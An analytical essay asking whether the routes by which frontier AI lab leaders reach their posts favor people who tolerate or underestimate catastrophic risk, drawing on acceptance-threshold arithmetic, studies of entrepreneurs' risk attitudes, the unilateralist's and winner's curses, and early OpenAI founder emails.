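# Does the way frontier AI lab leaders are selected favor appetite for risk?

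## What it means for a leader to tolerate catastrophic risk

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. The best known in late 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the AI arm of SpaceX. Their leaders decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Some of those decisions affect catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company. Each leader got the job through a series of filters, such as founding a company, persuading investors or outlasting rivals. Those filters may have favored people who differ from others in how much danger they see or how much they will accept.

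Some of these leaders say publicly that AI has a sizeable chance of ending in disaster, yet they keep building it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has put the risk at around 20%. Insiders call such a number p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who offers a figure himself, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Even if the number is a guess, a leader's decision to continue while sincerely putting the risk at one in four needs explaining.

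At least three explanations would fit the same conduct. The leader may have a low perceived risk, meaning that she thinks disaster is unlikely, whatever her colleagues say. She may have a high risk tolerance and accept a serious danger for the sake of the prize. Or she may be overconfident and believe that her company can manage a danger that it can't. A sincere estimate of 25% rules out the first explanation for the leader who gives it, but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", a remark that Axios also reported. Those two views are consistent if safeguards can keep the underlying risk from leading to disaster. Whether his confidence is justified depends on how good the safeguards turn out to be, which can't be judged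 from his remark.

### The acceptance threshold

A simple rule makes the differences visible. Suppose a person compares going ahead with leaving things as they are, and counts leaving things as they are as zero. If the project goes well she gains a benefit B. If it goes badly she suffers a loss L, and she gives the bad outcome a probability p. Her expected gain is (1 − p)B and her expected loss is pL, so she proceeds when

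(1 − p)B > pL.

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and dividing by B + L leaves p on its own. She proceeds as long as p is below

p* = B / (B + L).

A leader's acceptance threshold, p*, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which she would still go ahead. If she would lose as much as she stands to gain, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it falls to 10%, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, it falls to 1%.

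Under this rule, someone who puts p at 25% should proceed when 0.75B > 0.25L, so B must exceed a third of L. If L is the death of everyone she knows, B has to be enormous, such as the end of most disease or lasting abundance. Amodei also sees a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which may mean benefits on this scale.

Two leaders can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose one leader puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and values success at half of what she would lose in a catastrophe, so she will build if the probability is below 33%. A second leader puts the probability at 2%, but for her the loss is 19 times the gain, so her threshold is 5%. Both build. Then safety tests go badly, and each raises her estimate by five percentage points. The first leader, now at 30%, continues, while the second, now at 7%, stops. An outsider who had assumed that the calmer-sounding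 leader was less willing to stop would have been wrong.

Overconfidence lowers p, the leader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose she thinks that a certain kind of AI has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe without precautions, and that her lab's safeguards would prevent three-quarters of those catastrophes. Her p is then 10%. If the safeguards would really prevent only a quarter, the true probability is 30%. If the highest risk she would accept is 20%, she goes ahead when by her own values she should stop. Her threshold may be no higher than that of a critic who wants her to stop.

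That example shows overoptimism, which means rating one's prospects too high. Overconfidence can also take the form of overprecision, which means treating an estimate as more exact than it is. Overprecision makes no difference to a single decision under this rule, because the rule uses only the average of p, so a firm 10% and a vague 10% lead to the same answer. It matters when the person could wait and learn more, since someone who is already sure of her number sees little point in delaying.

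The rule has a weak spot, and it is the assumption that holding back leaves the world as it was. Rivals in the United States and China are building powerful models of their own, as Axios notes. Suppose that if our leader stops, they build anyway, with a probability q of catastrophe, and that her own benefit when they succeed is a smaller amount b. She should then compare

(1 − p)B − pL with (1 − q)b − qL.

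If her lab makes no difference to the danger, q equals p, the loss terms cancel, and she proceeds whenever B is larger than b, for any p below 1. If she thinks her lab is safer than the rest, the case for building is stronger. So a person with a high p and a very low tolerance for catastrophe could run a frontier lab without contradicting herself. The belief that others would build anyway may well be true, but it is convenient for anyone who wants to build, and it is hard to check because that requires knowing what would happen if she stopped.

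### Why a leader's threshold can differ from a bystander's

The head of a lab would lose roughly as much as anyone else by dying in a global catastrophe, but has more to gain from developing AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* describes the fortunes created by the company's stock-market listing in November 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was worth US$36 billion in July, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026). Lab leaders also gain fame and influence over how the technology turns out.

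A leader who seems to have an appetite for risk may just have more to gain from success. Suppose the bystander's share of the benefits of AI is 1 and the loss from a catastrophe is 19, so the bystander's threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The leader gets the same share and faces the same loss, but also collects a private benefit of 4, which raises her threshold to 5/24, or about 21%. If p is 10%, the bystander would stop and the leader would go on, even though they agree about the danger and have the same temperament.

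The size of the private benefit is unclear. B and L stand for whatever the person cares about, and a second ten billion dollars changes less in anyone's life than the first. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable. A fifth of $20 billion is still $4 billion, and deciding where the rest goes is a form of influence. Some benefits may not depend on success. Musk said in July 2025 that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would not turn out well, and that he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Seeing it happen is a benefit in both outcomes, so in the rule it adds to B and takes a little off L, though a passing remark can't show how much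 weight he gives it.

An unselfish leader can still have a high threshold. Someone who counts everybody's interests equally multiplies both the loss and the benefit by billions of people, so the ratio between them may not change. A sincere altruist who expects AI to cure most diseases may accept a probability of catastrophe that would horrify her neighbors.

Her neighbors could still object that they never consented, which the formula does not take into account. A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth a one-in-ten chance of death still has to ask the patient. Bystanders to AI development bear the loss without having agreed to the odds, and they may reject a gamble that someone else chose for them even if they would have chosen it themselves.

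Willingness to risk money is also different from willingness to risk lives. When Meta was planning an AI effort that would cost more than $100 billion, its finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Going ahead after such a warning is evidence of tolerance for financial loss. Most research on founders and chief executives measures this kind of tolerance, which does not by itself show that they would accept catastrophe.

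### Selection effects and treatment effects

If lab leaders accept more risk than other people, they may have done so before they took the post. That would be a selection effect, caused by how founders, investors and boards sorted people into the job. Or the job's pay or pressures may have changed them, which would be a treatment effect. Choosing different leaders would help with a selection effect, but under a treatment effect a more cautious successor would also come to accept more risk, so only changing the job itself would help.

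Treatment could work through any term in the rule. Liang's fortune more than doubled from about US$16.7 billion after a single funding round, so his B may have grown without any change in his character. Pressure to build fast is another route. Axios says leading AI companies face it from shareholders and investors, and that stock-market listings could strengthen it. Jeff Dean, who left his post as Google's chief scientist in August 2026 to start a company, said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't in the company's purest financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

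Leaders may also get used to risk. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said of the strain of his job, "You get used to anything". He also insisted that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. His remark about strain is not evidence that his view of the danger has changed, but a treatment effect, in which the job itself lowers a leader's perception of risk, could look like that kind of habituation.

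To tell the two effects apart, a researcher would want to measure the same people before and after they took the post, or compare them with candidates who narrowly missed it. No such data exist for the heads of half a dozen labs, so the evidence has to come from larger groups of founders and managers. How well that evidence applies to lab leaders depends partly on how each of them got the post.

### The leaders and the filters

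| Lab | Leader in late 2026 | Route to the post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Founder |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Founder |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Appointee |
| SpaceX's AI arm | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Founder and controlling owner |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Founder and controlling owner |
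| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder and controlling owner |

Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026. Until then its head was Demis Hassabis, a founder whose company Google had bought. Nolan reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations under Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, so studies of promotion inside companies fit him better than studies of founders do.

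Meta is a mixed case because Zuckerberg makes the final decisions, but Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, runs the daily work. Wang joined after Meta invested $14 billion in his data-labeling firm, Scale AI, according to The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026). SpaceX's AI arm began as Musk's separate company xAI. Chu (2026) reports in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk folded it into SpaceX in 2026 and now plans to call it SpaceXSI.

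Four filters select the leaders of frontier AI labs. The first is the decision to found or join a lab, which may favor both people who mind risk less and people who perceive less of it. The second is funding, since investors choose whose plans to back. The third is winning promotion or outlasting other candidates, and confidence may help with that whether or not the facts support it. The fourth is keeping the post once the board, staff or shareholders have doubts.

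Few leaders have gone through all four in the standard way. Liang, for example, funded DeepSeek from his hedge fund. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes how he put in a controlling share himself when the company took its first outside money in June 2026. What venture capitalists look for in a founder had little to do with his rise.

The effects of weak filters can compound. Suppose one person in ten is highly tolerant of risk, and each filter lets such people through one and a half times as often as everyone else. After four filters, they make up 36% of those who remain. If one of the four instead favors cautious people by the same factor, the share is 20%.

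## Are founders less averse to risk than other people?

Founding a company is usually a bad bet. *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs*, a 2017 review by Kerr, Kerr and Xu, reports that more than half of startups stop operating within six years and that three-quarters of entrepreneurs leave with no equity. A well-known economic model by Kihlstrom and Laffont explains why some people take the bet anyway. In it, everyone can choose between a safe wage and a risky business, so the people least averse to risk start businesses and the rest work for them. If the model is right, the first step toward running a frontier lab, founding a company, already selects for high risk tolerance.

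Founders describe themselves as more willing to take risks than other people. When researchers offer them real gambles, founders differ less from ordinary employees than these descriptions suggest, and almost not at all from salaried managers. They still seem to mind losses slightly less.

### How researchers measure attitudes to risk

The easiest way to measure people's appetite for risk is to ask them. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, had Dutch entrepreneurs, managers and employees rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. But people may use the scale differently, and entrepreneurs may rate themselves higher because they know that others expect them to be daring.

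The same people then made choices with money at stake. In one task, they chose between a gamble with a 50% chance of €300 and otherwise nothing, and a sure sum that rose in ten steps from €25 to €250. The gamble is worth €150 on average, so someone who prefers a certain €125 gives up €25 on average to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call this risk aversion. The more often a person takes the sure sum, the more risk-averse they are.

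A second task measured loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Participants could accept or refuse a coin flip that would either win them €6 or lose them an amount from €1 to €10. With so little money involved, ordinary risk aversion should hardly matter, so a person who won't risk €4 to win €6 must be giving the loss extra weight.

The third task measured ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. People chose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with an unknown mixture, and they won a prize if they drew red. The researchers raised the prize for the unknown urn to see how much larger it had to be before people chose that urn.

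Other researchers infer risk attitudes from the choices people make. According to the review by Kerr and colleagues, Hvide and Panos looked at whether Norwegian men owned shares. Lazear looked at how widely earnings varied in the industry where a business-school graduate took a first job. These choices have real consequences, but they also depend on things other than attitudes to risk. For example, a man may own no shares because he has no money to invest.

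These methods disagree because they measure different things. Among the Dutch participants, the correlation between the self-rating and the paid lottery was only 0.17, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. The self-rating also correlated with loss aversion (0.12) and ambiguity aversion (0.05). When people call themselves risk-takers, they apparently have in mind a mixture of their attitudes to risk, loss and ambiguity.

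The choice of method can reverse the answer. Stewart and Roth pooled 14 studies and concluded that entrepreneurs were more willing to take risks than managers. Miner and Raju then assembled 14 other studies that used projective tests instead of self-reports. In a projective test, a researcher interprets a person's response to open-ended material. In those studies, entrepreneurs appeared more cautious than managers. Kerr and colleagues' review calls the evidence on entrepreneurs and managers inconclusive.

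### Self-image and paid choices

The closest look at people who start technology companies comes from a survey of shared offices. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, analyzed answers from 999 people at CIC, a shared-office company, in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis. CIC began next door to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once housed Android. Founders, hired leaders and staff worked in the same buildings, so comparing them avoids many differences of place and industry.

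Respondents rated how much they enjoyed taking risks in general and how much they enjoyed financial risks. The third measure was whether they chose a $5 gift card or entry into a draw for one worth $2,000 as their reward for taking part. Founders were the most tolerant of risk, scoring 22% to 41% higher on the three measures than employees who had never filed a patent. Chief executives and other leaders who had not founded their company scored 13% to 24% higher than those employees, and employees with patents scored 5% to 16% higher.

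The draw is the only one of the three measures that doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. A ticket was worth $2 on average, less than half the value of the sure gift card. Yet 59% of those who rated their general appetite for risk at 7 or below still chose it, as did 71% of those who rated it at 8 or above. The choice may reflect a liking for long shots, which could be useful to a startup founder, but participants had little to lose. The gap between founders and hired leaders was also weakest on this measure. Kerr and colleagues suggest that founders may exaggerate their daring to fit the popular image of an entrepreneur.

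A bigger survey found a similar result and has the same weakness. In *What 20,000 People Taught Us About Entrepreneurship and Startups*, Greenberg and Over analyzed answers from people who took an online test of whether they might make good founders. Agreement with "I am willing to take large risks" had a correlation of 0.29 with having started a company. Apart from age, it was the best predictor among the 73 variables they tried. But all the users chose to take the test, and they reported both their character and their business history themselves. Someone may call herself a risk-taker because she has already started a company.

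Koudstaal and colleagues compared self-image with behavior in the same people. Their first experiment covered 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more aversion.

| Measure | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, reversed | 3.10 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| Paid lottery | 5.03 | 5.17 | 5.78 |
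| Loss aversion | 4.77 | 5.08 | 5.29 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 5.88 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

Dividing each gap by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals differ, makes the rows comparable. Entrepreneurs rated themselves about 0.33 standard deviations less averse to risk than managers did. In the paid lottery that gap was 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. The gap in loss aversion was 0.12, small but statistically reliable. Entrepreneurs and managers both took more risk in the lottery than employees, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The differences in ambiguity aversion disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and similar factors.

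Losing ten euros is very different from losing a company, so the researchers ran a second experiment with other measures. They offered half of each group the chance to buy a bread tray and gave the other half a tray they could sell. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, because parting with it feels like a loss. Employees asked 2.00 times what other employees would pay, while the ratio was 1.86 for managers and 1.65 for entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs were again less loss averse than managers in a larger gamble, with €300 to win and up to €350 to lose. When the choices involved only gains or only losses, the two groups behaved alike.

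Most of these entrepreneurs had little in common with the head of an AI company. In the first experiment, 43% of them employed one person or nobody, so the researchers looked separately at the 446 who had incorporated their businesses. This group took more risk in the paid lottery than managers in general, but no more than the 66 chief executives in the sample. They were, however, less loss averse than the chief executives too. Only about one participant in 62 in the first round, and one in 196 in the second, received any money from the paid tasks, so some may have treated the choices as hypothetical.

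In *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (2013), Holm, Opper and Nee found even less difference among the heads of established industrial firms. They visited 700 chief executives in China's Yangzi delta, more than three-quarters of whom had founded or co-founded their firm, and compared them with 200 residents of similar age and sex. Each participant made four sets of choices and was paid for one set, which earned an executive about half a day's income on average. The executives were no more willing than the residents to take gambles with known odds. They were more cautious when one option was a sure sum, but that difference did not hold after adjusting for income and background. The two groups also behaved alike when the odds were unknown.

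The executives did take more risk than other participants when the result depended on what someone else did. In one task, participants could take a fixed payment for each quiz question they answered correctly, or enter a contest with three strangers in which the winner earned ten times as much per answer as the losers. Executives would give up a higher fixed payment than other participants would to enter the contest. They were also more willing to let a stranger decide how much money they got, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Holm and colleagues found no sign that these tendencies grew with years in business, which suggests a selection effect more than a treatment effect. But every firm had survived at least three years, so the study could not detect anything its executive learned early on. Koudstaal and colleagues leave open whether entrepreneurs start out less loss averse or become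 so.

From these results, the founding filter seems modest, and its apparent strength depends on whom founders are compared with. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and we call the boldest tenth of employees highly tolerant of risk. The lottery gap between Dutch entrepreneurs and employees would then make about 16% of entrepreneurs highly tolerant, close to the filter strength assumed in the earlier four-filter example. If we instead define the threshold by the boldest tenth of managers, the figure is only about 11%. A researcher who leaves a senior post at one lab to found another is probably better compared with the managers.

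### What happens after the founding

Starting a company may call for a different attitude to risk than making it succeed. Hvide and Panos followed about 400,000 Norwegian men, using share ownership as a sign of risk tolerance. Men who owned shares were around 50% more likely to start a firm later, but their firms had roughly 25% lower sales than those of other founders. Hvide and Panos suggest that risk-tolerant people will start a company with a mediocre idea, while cautious people do so only with an excellent one. The review by Kerr and colleagues also cites a pooled analysis of 60 studies, in which willingness to take risks was associated with wanting to start a business but not with doing well at it. In German data, entrepreneurs with a moderate tolerance for risk gave up least often.

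On this evidence, the boldest founders should fail more often, so those who remain may be less bold as a group than those who started. Greenberg and Over report the opposite. Among founders who used their tool, willingness to take large risks correlated at 0.21 with a measure of success based on funds raised, sale price and valuation. Both findings could hold, because sales and survival depend on running a sound business, while the highest valuations go to a few enormous winners. Founders may also be more likely to describe themselves as willing to take large risks after one has paid off.

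Risk tolerance seems to matter more where the work is uncertain. *Founder Personality and Scaling Decisions in Entrepreneurial Firms* (Becker, Hottenrott and Mukherjee, 2025) found that, among 4,732 young German companies, those with more risk-tolerant founders were more likely to do research and development and spent more on it. Frontier labs spend heavily on research whose results are hard to predict, so this finding is more relevant to them than averages that include plumbers and shopkeepers.

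*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2024) compared the personalities of founders of 21,187 startups with those of the general population, but did not directly examine their attitudes to risk. Successful founders tended to be more energetic, less modest and fonder of novelty and variety. The researchers sorted founders into six types and found that larger teams with a mixture of personalities were more likely to succeed. A liking for novelty may lead someone to take risks, but it does not show that they would accept a high chance of disaster.

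Freiberg and Matz estimated the personalities of 10,500 founders from their Twitter posts, then examined which traits helped them raise money and which helped them exit successfully by selling the company or taking it public. According to Columbia Business School's summary, conscientiousness, which covers diligence and planning, helped founders raise early funding but could hurt their chances of a successful exit. Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, hurt at every stage. The shared-office survey had found founders to be slightly more neurotic than employees. If both results are right, anxious people are somewhat more likely to start companies, but calmer founders are more likely to raise money and exit successfully. That doesn't necessarily mean calmer founders are more willing to take risks, since they may just perceive less risk.

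### Seeing less risk or minding it less

Becker and colleagues use a model of investment that shows how hard these two are to tell apart. A founder decides how much to put into a project. Let m be the return she expects on each euro, r her aversion to risk and σ² the variance she perceives in the returns, meaning how widely she thinks they could swing. Each euro adds m to her expected return, but the discomfort of uncertainty grows with the square of the amount x that she invests. Leaving out anything that doesn't depend on x, she maximizes

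mx − ½rσ²x².

The best amount is the one at which another euro would add as much discomfort as return, so m = rσ²x, and

x* = m / (rσ²).

A founder who is half as averse to risk as her neighbor invests twice as much. So does a founder who is as averse as the neighbor but thinks the returns are half as variable. Someone who sees only the size of the investment can't tell whether the founder is less averse to risk or believes there is less of it. Overestimating the expected return, m, would also raise the investment.

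Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) point out in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* that overconfidence can look like low risk aversion. Paid lotteries avoid this confusion because the experimenter tells participants the odds. Founders behave much like managers when they know the chance is 50%, yet they choose careers with worse odds than a manager's. This suggests, but does not prove, that founders differ partly in what they believe about their chances.

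Direct evidence suggests that entrepreneurs tend to be optimistic. Shane found that American entrepreneurs were five times as likely to expect $10 million in sales as to reach it. A Canadian study found that 820 inventors trying to commercialize an idea were more optimistic in general than other people and also overestimated their scores on a quiz. An advisory service had told some of the inventors that their inventions had limited prospects, and the more optimistic ones kept spending time and money anyway. Overestimating the quiz score had no such effect, so general optimism seems to have mattered more than overconfidence in their own knowledge. The review by Kerr and colleagues describes both studies, along with a Swedish one in which entrepreneurs were more optimistic about the national economy than other people but made smaller forecasting errors, perhaps because the economy did well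 in those years.

Some founders take a bad financial bet because they get something else from it. One American study found that the typical person who had run a business for ten years earned 35% less than they would have in a paid job. Cooper and Saral (2020), in *The Behavioral Approach to Entrepreneurship*, note that people persist anyway, including some who have already failed once, so they must value something besides money. They may value independence. They may also value competition, since the Chinese executives were more willing than their neighbors to enter the quiz contest, even though they rated their chances no higher. Both add to the benefit B in the earlier rule, and a desire to win should matter most in a field where rivals are racing each other.

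Åstebro and colleagues conclude that risk attitudes, overconfidence and tastes of this kind each explain some of what founders do, but that none explains all of it. That seems right, and it means that we can't infer how much risk a person tolerates just from the fact that they founded a company.

### Narcissism and other "dark" traits

A separate line of research asks whether people who reach the top of companies are unusually self-absorbed or manipulative. Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, applied it to AI in *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), an opinion piece published just after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman. He discusses overconfident risk-taking, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and abusiveness, and says each can help or harm a company. A narcissistic chief executive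 may attract investors and talented staff with big promises, but then refuse to listen when a plan is failing.

Watkins argues that an ordinary technology firm can live with this trade-off because failure mostly loses money. He compares advanced AI to a weapon of mass destruction and notes that armed forces screen the people who control such weapons. He tested none of today's AI leaders, so his article is not evidence that any of them has these traits, though his conclusion about screening could be sound even if none of them does. His sample questionnaire begins with "I am a risk-taker", a statement that many harmless founders would agree with.

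Watkins questioned Altman's fitness for the job partly because Altman had once described keeping guns, antibiotics and gas masks in case of a lethal virus or a war. But a person who prepares for disaster may well think it more likely than other people do and go to some trouble to avoid its effects, so the remark fits a heightened sense of danger at least as well as a high tolerance for risk.

Chief executives rarely take personality tests, so researchers often infer their personalities from public material. They have scored narcissism by the size of an executive's photograph in the annual report, or by how often she says "I" in interviews. But a designer may have chosen the photograph, and the executive may be repeating a speechwriter's words. A founder who is raising money also has good reason to sound more certain than she feels. Success brings larger photographs and more interviews, so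 it can distort the measure and may then look like the result of narcissism.

Posts on social media have the same problems, because people write them for an audience and some have staff write them. This matters less for a study like Freiberg and Matz's, because random errors in 10,500 personality estimates largely cancel out, and the averages can be informative even when most of the individual estimates are poor. Six lab heads are too few for errors to cancel out reliably, and a score for any one of them based on speeches or posts could be badly wrong without anyone being able to tell.

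### From savings to catastrophe

None of these studies looks separately at the founders or staff of frontier AI labs. We can't infer much about someone's tolerance for financial risk even from her having founded a lab. Hall and Woodward calculated, from the actual payoffs of companies backed by venture capital, that a person with ordinary risk aversion and about $189,000 would be indifferent between founding such a company and taking a job at the market salary. With more money than that, she should prefer to found. Musk and Liang were so rich when they started their labs that they could have lost the whole investment and stayed rich.

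A person's attitude to risk may also differ from one part of life to another. Kerr and colleagues warn in their review that how someone feels about driving a fast car could be unrelated to how she feels about risks to her career or finances. Even within one experiment about money, the Dutch participants' scores in the lottery and the loss task had a correlation of only 0.05, and catastrophic risk is much less like a lottery than the loss task is. In all these experiments, the participants gambled only for themselves, with sums they could afford. Someone who is careless with her own savings may be very careful with other people's lives, or the reverse.

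Ambiguity aversion is arguably the most relevant measure, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe the way they know the odds of a coin flip. Neither the Dutch nor the Chinese study found that entrepreneurs were more comfortable with unknown odds than comparable people.

Suppose, though, that the difference in loss aversion did carry over in full. Koudstaal and colleagues estimated that the typical entrepreneur in their second experiment counted a loss 1.71 times as heavily as an equal gain, while the typical manager counted it 1.87 times as heavily. If λ stands for that weight, the acceptance threshold becomes

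p* = B / (B + λL).

For the earlier bystander, whose loss from a catastrophe was 19 times the benefit of success, the threshold is 2.7% with a manager's loss aversion and 3.0% with an entrepreneur's. With no loss aversion (λ = 1), it is the original 5%. The private benefit in that example raised a leader's threshold to about 21%. For her attitude to losses alone to raise it that far, she would have to weigh a loss only a fifth as heavily as an equal gain, which is far from typical of the entrepreneurs in these experiments.

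## Why those who judge the danger lowest are likeliest to build

Even if founders tolerate as much risk as everybody else, those who build could still be an unusual group, because people are more likely to build if they think the danger is low. Suppose that a hundred people could each start a lab, and that each would do so only if they put the probability of catastrophe below 20%. The true probability is 30%, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. About 16 of them will put the danger below 20% and build. Their average estimate will be about 15%, half the true figure. An outsider would see 16 people accept a gamble that 84 refuse, and might well attribute the difference to temperament.

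### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out the general version of this problem. Any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the step serves the common good, and relies on her own judgment. If the step is harmful, then the more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them thinks it is good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

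Let the true value of the step be −1, so that everyone would be better off without it. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. She acts if her estimate is above zero, which happens when her error is larger than +1. On a bell curve the chance of that is 16%, so a single actor holds back 84% of the time. Five actors all hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten actors the chance is 82%. In general, if F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x, then the chance that at least one of N actors takes a step of negative value V is

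P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. If the ten had averaged their estimates, they would probably have got the right answer, since independent errors tend to cancel. But the highest estimate decides what happens, and it gets further from the truth as the group grows. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) noted that optimism bias would raise the danger further but is a separate problem. If founders tend to be optimists, as some studies of entrepreneurs suggest, AI could have both problems.

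The effect reverses when any one actor can block a step, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can by veto. The most pessimistic actor then decides. No AI lab has a veto over the others, so among labs the effect favors building.

### What weakens the result

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but AI leaders' errors surely aren't. The leaders read the same research and several used to work together, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The table gives the chance that at least one actor takes the harmful step under different assumptions about the errors.

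| Errors | One actor | Five actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| Half of the variance shared | 16% | 41% | 54% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, half as large | 2% | 11% | 21% |

When actors tend to make the same errors in judging the danger, it is less likely that any of them will build. This is little comfort, because when the shared error is optimistic, most of them build at once, and each can cite the others as evidence that the project is sensible.

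The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from the restraint of others. A careful actor would notice that her decision matters only if everyone else has held back, and would ask what they had seen that she hadn't. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious this should make her if the values of possible projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With four actors, each should act only if her estimate is above 1. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step then falls from about 50% to 9%, while a good project with a value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. They doubt that real people reason like this, and founders of AI labs would find it particularly hard, because they can see the rivals who are building but can't easily see the researchers who considered starting a lab and decided against it.

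If a project's true value is +1, 84% of the actors go ahead, and they overrate it by only about 0.3 on average. If its true value is −1, those who go ahead overrate it by about 1.5 on average. So if building advanced AI is a mistake, which the curse can't settle, the builders are probably the people who misjudged it most. The larger the number of qualified people who have declined to build, the more suspicious we should be of those who haven't.

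Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were so deferential to authority that a little extra unilateralism did them good. I think the objection is strong for ordinary inventions but much weaker when a single failure could prevent any further invention.

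### The winner's curse

Auctions have a similar problem. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $100 million, and their estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest of the five estimates will average about $112 million, so a company that bids its own estimate tends to win when that estimate is too high, and therefore to lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bidders want something valuable for themselves, whereas people subject to the unilateralist's curse are trying to help everyone, and the head of an AI company may have both motives.

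In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies the winner's curse to AI developers, arguing that the company most willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risks. A company that underestimates a common kind of accident soon has several and learns from them, but one that underestimates a rare catastrophe may get no warning. Trout thinks young companies are especially prone to this mistake because they have little experience, whereas insurers have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain.

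Trout argues by analogy and offers no measurements of what AI developers believe. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in the conclusion that developers misjudge risk. The logic doesn't depend on who puts it forward, though, and it extends the unilateralist's curse from whether labs build to how fast they go. Even among people who have all decided to build, the one who sees the least danger has the least reason to slow down.

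### Founders who feared AI

Several heads of frontier labs have said for years that AI is dangerous, and some gave the danger as a reason for starting their labs. A low estimate of the danger therefore doesn't fully explain who ends up running these labs.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit against Altman made its founders' private emails public. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*,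 a collection from court records. In November, according to emails OpenAI published, Altman planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

The founders also feared that the wrong person would win. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk in 2016 saying that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people in all areas). They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, but they told Musk that the company structure he wanted would let him become a dictator too.

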